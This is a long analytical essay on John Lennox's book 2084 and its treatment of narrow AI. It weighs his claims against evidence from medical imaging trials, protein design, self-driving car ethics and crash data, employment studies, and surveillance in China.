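# John Lennox on the benefits and harms of narrow AI in 2084

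## John Lennox, his book 2084 and what he means by narrow AI

John Lennox is an Irish mathematician and philosopher of science and an emeritus professor at the University of Oxford. He argues publicly for the truth of Christianity and has debated prominent atheists, including Richard Dawkins, Christopher Hitchens and the Oxford chemist Peter Atkins. In 2020 he published *2084: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, a book for general readers about where artificial intelligence (AI) may be taking the human race. A much enlarged second edition, *2084 and the AI Revolution*, followed in 2024. The title, which Atkins suggested, plays on George Orwell's *1984*. Much of the book discusses plans to remake human beings through technology and what the Bible offers instead. Two chapters deal with the AI that people already use, which Lennox calls narrow AI. In one he considers whether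 it makes the future bright, and in the other whether the future is perhaps not so bright after all.

Lennox does not work in AI and says so openly. The book grew out of an invitation to lecture on AI and the Book of Genesis, and in Mind Matters' *Why Oxford's John Lennox Wrote a Book on AI Promises and Threats* (2021) he recalled telling the organisers that they had come to the wrong person. In the preface to the second edition, which Muehlenberg quotes with page numbers in *John Lennox on AI* (2024), he describes his background as mathematics and the philosophy of science, "not directly in AI". He defends writing the book anyway on page 10 of the first edition, arguing, as Costi reports in *How should Christians respond to Artificial Intelligence?*, that a person can hold "an informed view about the ethics of applying such things" without knowing how to build an autonomous vehicle or weapon.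 In the second edition, which a Romanian publisher has sampled as *2084 și revoluția AI* (2025), he extends the argument to shopping. He says shoppers can judge the loss of privacy from a system that monitors their purchases without being able to program one, because the loss affects them directly.

This defence is reasonable when everyone agrees on what the machine does, but weaker when the moral question depends on what a machine could do. A reader commenting on Costi's review argued that you can have an informed view on the ethics of time travel without being able to build a time machine, but that the view will never matter if time travel is impossible. A writer who doesn't understand the technology may also underrate it and dismiss a problem shortly before it becomes practical.

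In *John Lennox: How AI Raises the Stakes for All of Us*, an excerpt from pages 95 to 97 of the first edition, Lennox (2020) suggests that unjustified speculation about AI tends to come from people with little hands-on experience of it, and that those who build the systems predict more cautiously. This rule of thumb has not held up well. In a February 2026 webinar, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Lennox himself relayed a drastic forecast about jobs from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, and spoke of Nobel laureates in the field who fear they cannot control what they have made.

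### The two editions

The first edition has 13 chapters, which Montoya (2020) lists by title in *2084*. Chapters 4 and 5 cover narrow AI. Zondervan released the second edition, *2084 and the AI Revolution, Updated and Expanded Edition*, on November 26, 2024. It has 17 chapters, and the two on narrow AI are now chapters 6 and 7. Two of the four added chapters come before these and deal with what AI is and with ethics. The other two come directly after, and one of them, "Big Brother Meets Big Data", covers privacy. The first edition had already raised that subject on page 67, where it discusses data harvested through social media, a page after it discusses jobs.

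| Subject | First edition (2020) | Second edition (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI: is the future bright? | Chapter 4 | Chapter 6 |
| Narrow AI: perhaps not so bright after all? | Chapter 5 | Chapter 7 |
| Privacy and big data | No separate chapter | Chapter 8 |
| Virtual reality and the metaverse | No separate chapter | Chapter 9 |
| Upgrading humans | Chapter 6 | Chapter 10 |
| Artificial general intelligence: is the future dark? | Chapter 7 | Chapter 11 |

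Lennox summarises the chapters at the front of the second edition so that readers can choose where to begin. He says Chapter 6 begins with familiar uses of AI in e-mail, digital assistants, robotics, autonomous vehicles, manufacturing and medicine. It then covers hard scientific problems that AI has helped to solve, chiefly protein folding (how a chain of amino acids takes up its three-dimensional shape). He writes that research is moving quickly and promises a bright future, but also has negative aspects.

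Chapter 7 is about those negative aspects. It begins with the trouble AI can cause at every stage of work, from the job interview to dismissal. It then covers education, from intrusive monitoring in Chinese schools to essays written with ChatGPT. This leads Lennox to discuss large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, which learn from billions of words of text and can write convincingly on many subjects. He moves from their competence to the fear that AI could escape human control, the call by many industry leaders for a moratorium on research, and the laws that might be needed. The chapter ends with autonomous weapons.

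Chapter 8 is about the data that people give to very large companies, mostly through their smartphones. Lennox uses "surveillance capitalism", a term from the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff, to mean the use of personal data for profit without permission. He uses his own phrase, "surveillance communism", for state monitoring, chiefly in China, though he notes that other countries are importing the model.

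The 2024 edition remains his latest book on AI. He has since published *God, AI and the End of History*, but in the webinar of 17 February 2026 he said that it is really an exposition of the Book of Revelation and that his publishers had wanted AI in the title (Forum of Christian Leaders, *God, AI, and the End of History*, 2026).

### One machine, one task

In an interview about the first edition of *2084*, Bible Gateway's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, Lennox defines narrow AI as a system made up of a powerful computer, a large database, and a program that picks out the wanted patterns from that database. Its purpose is usually to do one thing that would normally take human intelligence, faster and more efficiently than people can.

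One of Lennox's regular examples, an online bookshop's recommendations, shows how the parts work together. The shop keeps records of what its customers have bought and looked at. A program compares one customer's records with everyone else's to find people with similar habits, and the computer does this quickly enough to suggest a book while the customer is still browsing. A good bookseller could have made the same suggestion, but making suggestions is all the system can do. His favourite medical example, a program that compares a chest X-ray with a store of labelled ones, works the same way.

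Such a system is narrow because it is restricted to one task. On page 24 of the first edition, Lennox writes of "a deliberately programmed competence only in a single, restricted domain". The wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Mind Matters' *Exclusive!: John Lennox Answers Our Questions About AI in 2084* also quotes their example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion but could not play checkers, let alone drive a car or make a scientific discovery.

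Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, would be able to do every task for which people need intelligence, and do it better and faster than they can, as Lennox describes it in the C.S. Lewis Institute interview *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impacts on Humanity*, recorded in June 2022. He considers it largely speculative. He also uses the term more broadly than most writers on AI do, applying it both to building a superintelligence from scratch on a material such as silicon and to enhancing living people with implants, drugs and genetic engineering.

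### Simulation without thought

Lennox insists that a narrow system does not think, whatever it achieves. He says it simulates intelligence, and he asks his readers to take the word "artificial" literally. Christian Today reported that in June 2026 he was still telling the podcaster Steven Bartlett that machines do not think, feel emotion or understand the redness of red.

He gives several reasons, and they do not all support the same conclusion. In the 2020 interview with Mind Matters, he agreed that an AI system's clever behaviour is really due to the people who built and programmed it. He also argues from the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", which he explains in The Singju Post's *John Lennox Unlocks the Truth about AI, Consciousness, and God*, the transcript of a podcast made shortly after the publishers had asked him for a revised edition. A man who knows no Chinese sits in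 a room with boxes of symbols and a set of rules. When someone passes in a question in Chinese, he uses the rules to find the matching symbols and passes out an answer, and the person outside believes that he understands the language. Lennox concludes that a machine could hold a convincing conversation without any consciousness or understanding.

Searle's room gives good answers. If Searle is right, fluent output does not prove that anyone inside understands, but his argument sets no limit on how difficult a question the room can answer. Lennox nevertheless treats consciousness as a barrier to ability. He told Christopher Reese, who interviewed him for *Christianity Today* in September 2020, that anyone who wants to make general AI will have to produce consciousness, which nobody knows how to define, let alone build. But in the later podcast he said that, for practical purposes, a system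 does not need consciousness if it does what normally takes a conscious person to do. The later statement fits his own definition of AGI, which mentions only performance, so an unconscious machine that did everything better and faster would qualify.

Nathan Barczi, a pastor and theologian who reviewed the second edition in the Center for Pastor Theologians' *2084 and the AI Revolution* (2025), saw a similar weakness. Lennox often disputes enthusiasts' claims that AI handles information better than people do, and Barczi replies that further progress could close any remaining gap. He wanted more on what it means to be human apart from capacities and performance.

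Only one of Lennox's arguments would set a firm limit on what machines can do. He is persuaded by the mathematician Roger Penrose's view that human minds can do things no algorithm can. Penrose builds on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Penrose argues that a mathematician can see that such a statement is true and must therefore be doing more than following rules. The usual objection is that the mathematician would first have to know that his own reasoning is consistent, which nobody has shown.

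### A system that fits neither box

Large language models already fit poorly into Lennox's scheme by the time of the second edition. He discusses them in chapter 7, under the heading of narrow AI, but describes them as able to write on many subjects. The same mismatch appears in the February 2026 webinar, where he defined the simplest kind of AI as a system that does "one and only one thing". A few minutes later he described asking ChatGPT for a film scene to illustrate a saying of Jesus. He said it produced a usable one in about half a minute, offered camera directions, and worked out how many cameras there should be and where they should stand.

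Language models first learn by predicting the next word, so one could argue that they do only one thing and therefore fit Lennox's definition of narrow AI. But his criterion concerns tasks that normally require human intelligence, and Deep Blue was narrow because it could only play chess. If predicting words counts as a single task, that task includes drafting a contract, writing a program and planning a film shoot, and calling a system "narrow" no longer indicates what it can or cannot do.

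The clearest case from 2026 comes from protein research, which Lennox himself uses to showcase narrow AI. The program that predicted how proteins fold fits his definition well because it learned from a large store of known structures and did one job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, describes general-purpose models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the laboratory figures. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound, with at least one success for every target. In a further round, the researchers tested 182 redesigned sequences for the binding loops of nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), and 128 (about 70%) bound.

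Specialised tools have not become redundant. In the first round, specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. RFdiffusion, a program built only for protein design, had a success rate of 19%, according to its developers' original paper. So GPT-6.2 is not an AGI in Lennox's sense, which requires a machine to be better at everything. But it is hardly narrow either. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, a model from the same family, as filling in online forms, updating customer records, analysing scientific data, building websites, and installing and testing software. Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave driving a car and making a scientific discovery as examples of things far beyond a chess program's abilities. Today one family of models does office work and contributes to laboratory biology, so it fits neither of Lennox's two categories.

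Lennox has noticed the movement. In the webinar he spoke of researchers "putting narrow AI systems together" and said that AI was showing signs of agency "in a very restricted but real sense". His example was a developer who described an app in plain English, left the machine alone for a few hours and came back to a finished, tested product containing design decisions he had never thought of. This is hard to reconcile with what Lennox told the C.S. Lewis Institute in 2022, that the machine simply does what its program lays down. The example also weakens the idea that all the intelligence on display belongs to the programmer, which makes it harder to say who is responsible when such a system does harm.

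Most of his ethical argument does not depend on whether a system is classed as narrow AI. He told Reese that the same recognition technique can help the police find a terrorist or help a state suppress a minority, and that people should control such advances and give them an ethical framework rather than resist them. That holds whether the recognition program stands alone or is one function of a general model. His complaint that companies take and sell personal data without permission applies whatever type of software they use. The classification also doesn't affect the central moral question about autonomous weapons, which is whether a machine should select and attack a target without a further human decision. His warning against treating machines as conscious beings applies however many tasks they can do.

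The fear of losing control of AI is different, because it grows with the range of things a system can do and how long it acts unsupervised. Many writers reserve that fear for AGI. Lennox put it in chapter 7, among the problems of systems already in use, a choice that has held up better than the chapter's title.

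## Medicine, research and self-driving cars: measured results and a thought experiment

### A million lung X-rays

Lennox usually begins with lung X-rays when he wants to show what narrow AI does well. In an October 2022 interview, Mind Matters' *Oxford's John Lennox Busts the "Computer Takeover" Myth*, he imagines a database of a million X-rays of diseased lungs, labelled by the world's top doctors. In his example, he catches Covid-19, the hospital photographs his lungs, and a program compares the picture with the million others and quickly returns a diagnosis "much more accurate than I would get from my local hospital". In June of that year, he had told the C.S. Lewis Institute that the result is generally better than a local doctor's. Two years earlier, he had used the same example with Reese to illustrate speed, without comparing the program with doctors.

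Unlike the program he describes, most diagnostic programs use the labelled X-rays during training and don't search through them when a patient arrives. A neural network is in effect a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Its developers feed in a labelled X-ray, and the formula produces a guess. A training procedure measures how far the guess is from the doctors' label, then shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the developers fix the numbers, and the program can run without the million X-rays. A new patient's X-ray goes through the fixed formula, which returns a score for each abnormality it covers.

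This difference affects how far a doctor should trust the answer. A trained network can't show the doctor matching films, as a program that looked up similar cases could, and it may have learned something irrelevant that happened to accompany disease in the training pictures, such as the type of scanner. Good labels therefore do not guarantee good results in a hospital with different patients and machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how doctors perform with AI, lists such shortcuts among the typical errors of these systems. It also describes a program for predicting sepsis that hospitals were already using. When researchers checked the program independently, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

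### Does the program beat the local doctor?

Some evidence does favour Lennox. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 2,568 chest X-rays in which radiologists scored 0.71 on that same scale, radiologists with AI help 0.81, and the AI alone 0.96. But the researchers in that study selected the X-rays retrospectively and deliberately included extra ones with particular findings. Most people X-rayed on an ordinary day have nothing seriously wrong, and a program that does well on a selected set may raise many false alarms among them.

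Woznitza and colleagues ran a trial that closely resembled Lennox's example. A commercial program read 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors in England had requested between July 2023 and December 2024. On randomly chosen days, it also moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. The median wait for a report was 34 hours on those days and 47 on the others. Patients with lung cancer were diagnosed after 44 days instead of 46, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers attributed the lack of a clear improvement in diagnosis times partly to hospitals' limited capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange follow-up scans and appointments.

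The trial tested the queue, not the program's accuracy, and the people writing the reports could see the AI's marks on every day of the study. The results still give some idea of the accuracy. Of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the program had called the X-ray abnormal in 503 cases and the human report in 472. But the program also raised many false alarms, and anyone who calls enough films abnormal will miss few cancers. Experts reviewed most of the films on which the program and the report had disagreed. In that group, the program had correctly marked a nodule (a small spot that may be a tumour) on 1,306 films and wrongly marked one on 5,783.

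EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports on a smaller study in Munich, in which five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the X-rays of 1,200 patients five times, once unaided and once with each of four commercial AI programs. Three of the radiologists worked 6 to 17 seconds faster per case with the programs, and four felt more confident. No program consistently made them more accurate, and for some findings, some radiologists did worse with certain programs because of extra false alarms.

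These studies don't support Lennox's general claim that the machine usually beats the local doctor. The claim may be true for a particular program and a particular disease when the doctor is tired or inexperienced, but none of the studies shows that it holds for chest X-rays in everyday use.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence for his optimism comes from breast cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms (breast X-rays). In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI program first sorted the examinations, sending some to one radiologist and some to two, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity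 comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sánchez gives the detection figures from an earlier analysis of the same women.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
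| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists in the AI group found about 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work. The last row shows the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening, so a high rate suggests that screening is missing dangerous tumours. The AI group had slightly fewer, but the difference could easily be chance. The researchers aimed only to show that the AI group's rate was no more than 20% higher. They narrowly succeeded, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

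The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused the woman problems. Some of the extra cancers may be of that kind. The trial also took place in only one country's screening programme. A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial compared doctors who had the program with doctors who did not. It did not test Lennox's scenario of a patient alone with a computer and a database.

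Sánchez found similar benefits in colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In a trial of 685 patients, software that marked suspicious spots on the live video raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a separate study, the rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% among doctors who went back to working without AI after using it routinely. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so some other change may explain the drop. If the effect is real, some of AI's future lead over local doctors will come from those doctors losing skill.

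### Rosalind Picard's wristband

Lennox's other medical example is the work of Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a fellow Christian. In 2020 he told Reese that she uses facial recognition techniques to find signs of seizures in children before they happen, and so prevents them. In 2022 he told the C.S. Lewis Institute that her smartwatches predict when a child is about to have a seizure and that this is saving lives.

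The device is a wristband that detects convulsive seizures after they have begun, so it does neither of these things. Onorati, Regalia and colleagues (2021), including Picard, tested it for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System*. One sensor measures movement, and another measures how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with activity in the part of the nervous system that prepares the body for stress. The software examines ten seconds of data at a time, estimates the probability of a convulsion, and sounds an alert if it is high enough. The developers trained the software partly on data from people brushing their teeth, clapping and riding bicycles over rough ground, so that it would learn to distinguish such movements from seizures.

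The study followed 152 patients in hospital epilepsy units, where neurologists identified the seizures independently from video and brain recordings. Thirty-six patients had a total of 66 convulsive seizures, and the wristband detected 65. The alert came on average 37 seconds after the seizure started. The wristband also gave 357 false alarms, a little under one a day for each patient, and children had more than adults. None of the false alarms came while patients were resting, which is valuable because the greatest danger is a seizure at night with nobody in the room.

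An alert after 37 seconds can still bring a parent in time to turn a child over and help with breathing. Picard told Christopher Watkin, who hosts the Gospel Coalition podcast *Silicon Spiritualities*, that the watch, which she wears herself, detects seizures and calls for help, and that a person is five or six times more likely to survive a life-threatening seizure if someone is there. She said her team is working on forecasting seizures but cannot yet do so with full accuracy. Lennox has good reason to admire the device, which may well save lives, though the hospital study measured alerts and not deaths.

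Seizure prediction is still at the research stage. Esparza, Hebdon and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of non-invasive biomarkers for seizure forecasting in pediatric epilepsy*, state that no device on the market predicts seizures. Their August 2023 search found only eleven relevant studies, and they rated the certainty of the evidence in nine of them as low or very low. One of the better studies used wristband data from 69 patients, nearly all children, to forecast seizures about half an hour ahead. The forecasts beat chance in fewer than half the patients. Empatica, which makes the wristband, is still inviting American users to join a study to develop a forecasting program.

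### Protein folding

In the second edition, Lennox moves from medicine to research and calls the use of AI on protein folding a triumph. A protein's shape largely determines what it can do in the body. Chemists can read the order of the amino acids in a protein's chain fairly easily, but finding the protein's shape in the laboratory may take months or years.

AlphaFold, the best-known program for this job, comes from Google DeepMind. A researcher gives it the order of the amino acids, and it searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably in contact in the finished shape. A neural network trained on known structures uses such clues to predict the position of every atom and to estimate how reliable each part of the prediction is. Because it searches databases, AlphaFold fits Lennox's idea of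 a program consulting a database better than his own X-ray example does. It predicts the final shape and not the steps by which the chain gets there, so the word "folding" is slightly misleading.

Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for predicting protein structures, and the other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins by computer. Barczi, reviewing the second edition for the Center for Pastor Theologians, counts the prediction of protein structures among AI's unambiguous benefits and writes that it has dramatically accelerated the search for cures.

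In the GPT-6.2 experiments of November 2026, a general-purpose model designed proteins to bind chosen targets. This is protein design, the work for which Baker received his half of the prize. Design starts with a task, such as attaching to a particular molecule, and looks for a chain that will do it, whereas prediction starts with a chain and looks for its shape. Lennox was right to expect rapid progress here, but cures are further off. A protein that attaches to its target in a laboratory dish still has to prove safe and useful in patients, and most candidate drugs fail at that stage.

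### The old woman and the bus queue

Lennox counts self-driving cars among the benefits of narrow AI in the second edition of 2084, but in a 2022 interview with Mind Matters he uses them as an example of how quickly narrow AI raises ethical questions. He imagines a car whose sensors detect an old lady crossing the road. If the car avoids her, it will hit a queue of children waiting for a bus. He says that somebody has to program what the car does, and that the values built into it will be those of the programmers.

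The story makes a sound point about responsibility. A human driver in that position has perhaps a second to react, and most people would forgive whatever the driver did. A company that writes a rule for such cases has months to think, so it can't plead panic, and the rule applies to every car it sells. The point holds even if nobody wrote code about old ladies and children. Much of a modern car's behaviour comes from training on driving data, as the X-ray program's does from labelled films, but people still choose the data, decide which outcomes count as errors and approve the car for the road.

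He is less convincing when he says that the norms will "of course" be the programmers' own, because a legislature can take that choice away from them. In 2017 a German government ethics commission ruled out any distinction by age, sex or physical condition in an unavoidable accident, and Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving forbids systems that weigh human lives by personal characteristics. Under that rule a programmer could not make a car spare the children because they are young. The commission left open whether a car might be programmed to reduce the number of people hurt, so the number of people in the queue could still matter.

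A thought experiment cannot show how often such a choice arises, and engineers have long complained about this. Andrew Chatham, a principal engineer on Google's self-driving car project, told *The Guardian* in 2016 that his team had never met a case in which the car had to choose between hitting a pram and hitting a grandmother. He said that if one did occur, the car had probably made a mistake a few seconds earlier, and the answer would almost always be to brake hard. Lennox's dilemma arises only if the car sees both the woman and the children, cannot stop in time, and can still steer accurately into one or the other. At 25 miles an hour on a dry road, a car needs about eight metres to stop once the brakes are fully on. A driver who takes a second and a half to react travels about 17 metres before braking. A computer that reacts faster removes much of that distance and so prevents many of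 the situations that would force a choice.

The best reply to the engineers accepts that the dramatic case is rare. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (2019), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan argue that cars constantly distribute risk in more ordinary ways. When a car passes a cyclist, leaving more room makes the cyclist safer but brings the car nearer to an oncoming lorry, which puts its passengers at slightly more risk. No single decision of this kind kills anyone, but over billions of miles a difference of a few centimetres will help determine how many cyclists and how many passengers die. The programmers or their regulators have to choose the distance, so Lennox's question doesn't depend on the case of the old lady.

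### What the crash records show

The largest body of evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the taxis' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, using police records and adjusting for where the taxis drove. The study covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

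These differences are so large that only a very big flaw in the comparison could account for them. However, the company's own staff produced the figures. The cities have mild weather and Waymo has mapped them in detail, so the results are weak evidence about driving on a snowy country road or about another firm's cars. The study also covers too few miles to compare deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash for every 100 million miles, so even at that rate one would expect fewer than one in the whole study.

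For the old lady and the children, the drop in pedestrian injuries probably matters more than any rule about which of them to hit, because a car that rarely faces the dilemma protects both. Crash rates don't settle who should answer for the injuries that remain, though. That question arose in the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car made no choice between victims. US investigators found that its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian and that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and no programmer stood trial. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

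## Jobs, data harvesting and weapons: forecasts and reports of systems in use

### Two forecasts about jobs

When Lennox wrote about work in 2020, he had little data on how AI affected jobs, so he relied on forecasts. Costi reports that he cites two on pages 65 and 66 of the first edition. The first, from an article by Paul Ratner, is that AI should be better than people "at pretty much everything in about 45 years". The second, from an article by Anmar Frangoul, is that AI will create more jobs than it destroys. Lennox doesn't choose between them. "We just don't know with any precision how jobs will be affected," he writes, but he is sure that AI will affect them and already does.

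The 45 years match the main result of a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In 2016 they wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 answered. Their pooled answers gave an even chance that within 45 years unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The figure is therefore the middle of a wide spread rather than a predicted date. Grace's team also asked some of them when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the answer was 122 years. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so the two answers should be close. The 77-year gap suggests that the wording of the question greatly affected the estimates.

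Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and again in late 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys. Over the same period, the forecast date for a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts have mostly moved earlier since then, so Lennox's 45-year figure is out of date, though he was right not to base any argument on it.

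Frangoul's article was most likely his 2018 CNBC report on a forecast by the consultancy PwC, which expected AI and robots to displace about 7 million British jobs by 2037 and create about 7.2 million. That surplus is so small that slightly different assumptions would turn it into a loss. Fortune's *The Robot Takeover Is Coming* (2018) reports a similar forecast from the World Economic Forum, which expected 133 million new jobs worldwide and machines doing half of all workplace tasks by 2025. In the Forum's 2025 survey, employers said that machines did 22% of tasks and that people and machines shared another 30%. The comparison is rough because the Forum had changed its categories, but even counting half of the shared work as done by machines brings their total to only 37%.

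In the preface to the second edition, Lennox writes that the World Economic Forum expects AI to affect up to 40% of jobs worldwide, replacing many and improving others. The figure almost certainly comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Linklaters' *AI and the future of work* credits "almost 40% of global employment" to an IMF report released just before the Forum's January meeting in Davos, where AI dominated the discussions, so the mistake is understandable. The IMF's economists called a job exposed if AI's abilities overlapped heavily with those the job needs. They then estimated whether AI was more likely to help the worker or to take over the work. A judge's job is highly exposed, for example, but few societies would let a machine pass sentence unsupervised. The economists classed about 60% of jobs in rich countries as exposed and expected roughly half of those to benefit.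 Like the IMF, Lennox does not treat the 40% as a forecast of job losses.

### What has happened to employment

*Nearly half of bosses worldwide have plans to fire and replace you* (Royle, 2025) reports a World Economic Forum survey in which 41% of employers planned to reduce staff because of AI, although 70% planned to hire people with AI skills. *Four futures for jobs in the new economy* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) reports that about 54% of executives expected AI to displace existing jobs and 24% expected it to create new ones. Nearly 45% expected higher profit margins, but only 12% expected higher wages. These figures reflect plans and opinions, and studies of actual employment have produced conflicting results.

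The most worrying study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. It uses monthly records for millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. After late 2022, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. The researchers accounted for changes that affected a whole firm at once, so a bad year at particular companies can't easily explain the result.

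Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had made no measurable difference to either by the end of 2024, and they could rule out an average effect of more than about 1%. In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than it had in the early years of the internet. In a March 2026 study, economists at Anthropic, which sells AI systems and so has an interest in the answer, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but saw signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs.

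These results may be compatible. A firm that keeps its staff but stops recruiting graduates does not lower the average pay of existing workers, which the Danish study measured, but it does reduce the number of young employees in payroll data. Rising interest rates and a slump in technology hiring after the pandemic could also account for part of the American decline. Most of the data come from a period when workers were asking chatbots for help, before software agents could do a day's work unsupervised, so small effects up to 2025 are a poor guide to 2027. Lennox's cautious conclusion still stands, though there is now better evidence of who is likely to be hurt first.

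### From the bookshop to the state

In Mind Matters' *2084 vs 1984*, an interview about the first edition, Lennox says that the system behind an online bookshop's suggestions also collects information about where people go, whom they meet and what they like to buy, and that companies sell this information to third parties without permission. In 2022, with the C.S. Lewis Institute, he extended this argument about privacy to governments that use facial recognition to control people.

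People help companies collect their data, which troubles Lennox as much as the technology does. On page 68 of the first edition he quotes the journalist Libby Purves, who calls bringing a home assistant such as Alexa into the house a "dumb, reckless bit of self-bugging". He sometimes says both that people give up their data voluntarily and that companies take it without permission. The two claims can both be true, since choosing to carry a phone doesn't mean agreeing to the sale of its location history.

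He takes the middle of the argument from Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), but simplifies it. In Zuboff's account, a company collects far more data than it needs to run its service, uses the surplus to predict what people will click on, buy or do, and sells advertisers the benefit of those predictions. A company like Google has good reason to keep the raw data to itself, because they make its predictions better than its rivals'. Lennox's description fits data brokers better. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against several that had sold, without proper consent, phone location records revealing visits to places such as clinics and churches.

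Evidence that companies' data reach governments comes from the United States as well as China. A report to the US Director of National Intelligence, declassified in June 2023, confirmed that American intelligence agencies buy commercial data and acknowledged that the data include sensitive information on nearly everyone. A government can thus buy data that it might otherwise need a court's permission to collect.

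### Xinjiang and the social credit system

Lennox's main example of state control is Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live, and the core of his account is well documented. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police there used and found that it fed a central system that flagged people for investigation, for reasons as slight as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. Some of those people were then detained. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China had arbitrarily detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a large scale, and that this might amount to crimes against humanity.

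Lennox goes further in a different book, *God, AI and the End of History*. Muehlenberg (2025), in *Communism, Tyranny and Our AI Future*, quotes him as writing that every movement and conversation in the regional capital is recorded and that the re-education centres held over 1.5 million Uyghurs as of 2021. Outside estimates of the number detained start at about a million. China says it emptied the centres at the end of 2019, while researchers have found that courts sent many Uyghurs to ordinary prisons. But nobody has shown that the state records every conversation. Officers typed much of the information into the police system at checkpoints and during home visits, so the repression needed many people as well as machines.

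His account of China's social credit system is less reliable. Lennox writes, on pages 117 to 120 of the second edition, which Muehlenberg quotes, that each citizen starts with a number of points, "let's say 300", and earns more by paying debts on time, giving blood or reporting someone with a lot of foreign currency. He says that points bring better jobs, cheaper utilities and school places, and that much of the control relies on facial recognition and millions of cameras.

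Scholars who study the system, such as Jeremy Daum of Yale and Vincent Brussee, describe something more fragmented and much less advanced. It is a collection of government files and blacklists, many of them about businesses, with no national score for individuals. The best-known blacklist stops people who have failed to obey a court judgment, usually to pay a debt, from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. Some towns have tried points schemes. In the most famous, in Rongcheng, residents started with 1,000 points, but few places copied it in full, and from late 2020 the central government restricted the penalties local officials could impose. Most of this is ordinary record-keeping that uses little AI. The cameras belong mainly to police networks, a separate programme.

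In 2022 Lennox told the C.S. Lewis Institute that people in China are monitored all the time and lose the use of their credit cards if they step out of line, and that this is "actually working now". That is an overstatement. The book more carefully says the system will bring the world closer to a perfected dictatorship "if and when" it is standardised, digital and everywhere. A better example is China's Police Cloud System, which monitors people to sort them into seven categories, including those who "undermine stability". Lennox describes it on page 69 of the first edition, as Paul Luckraft noted in a 2020 review for Prophecy Today. The police built that system for surveillance, and their worst abuses, in Xinjiang, did not involve credit scores.

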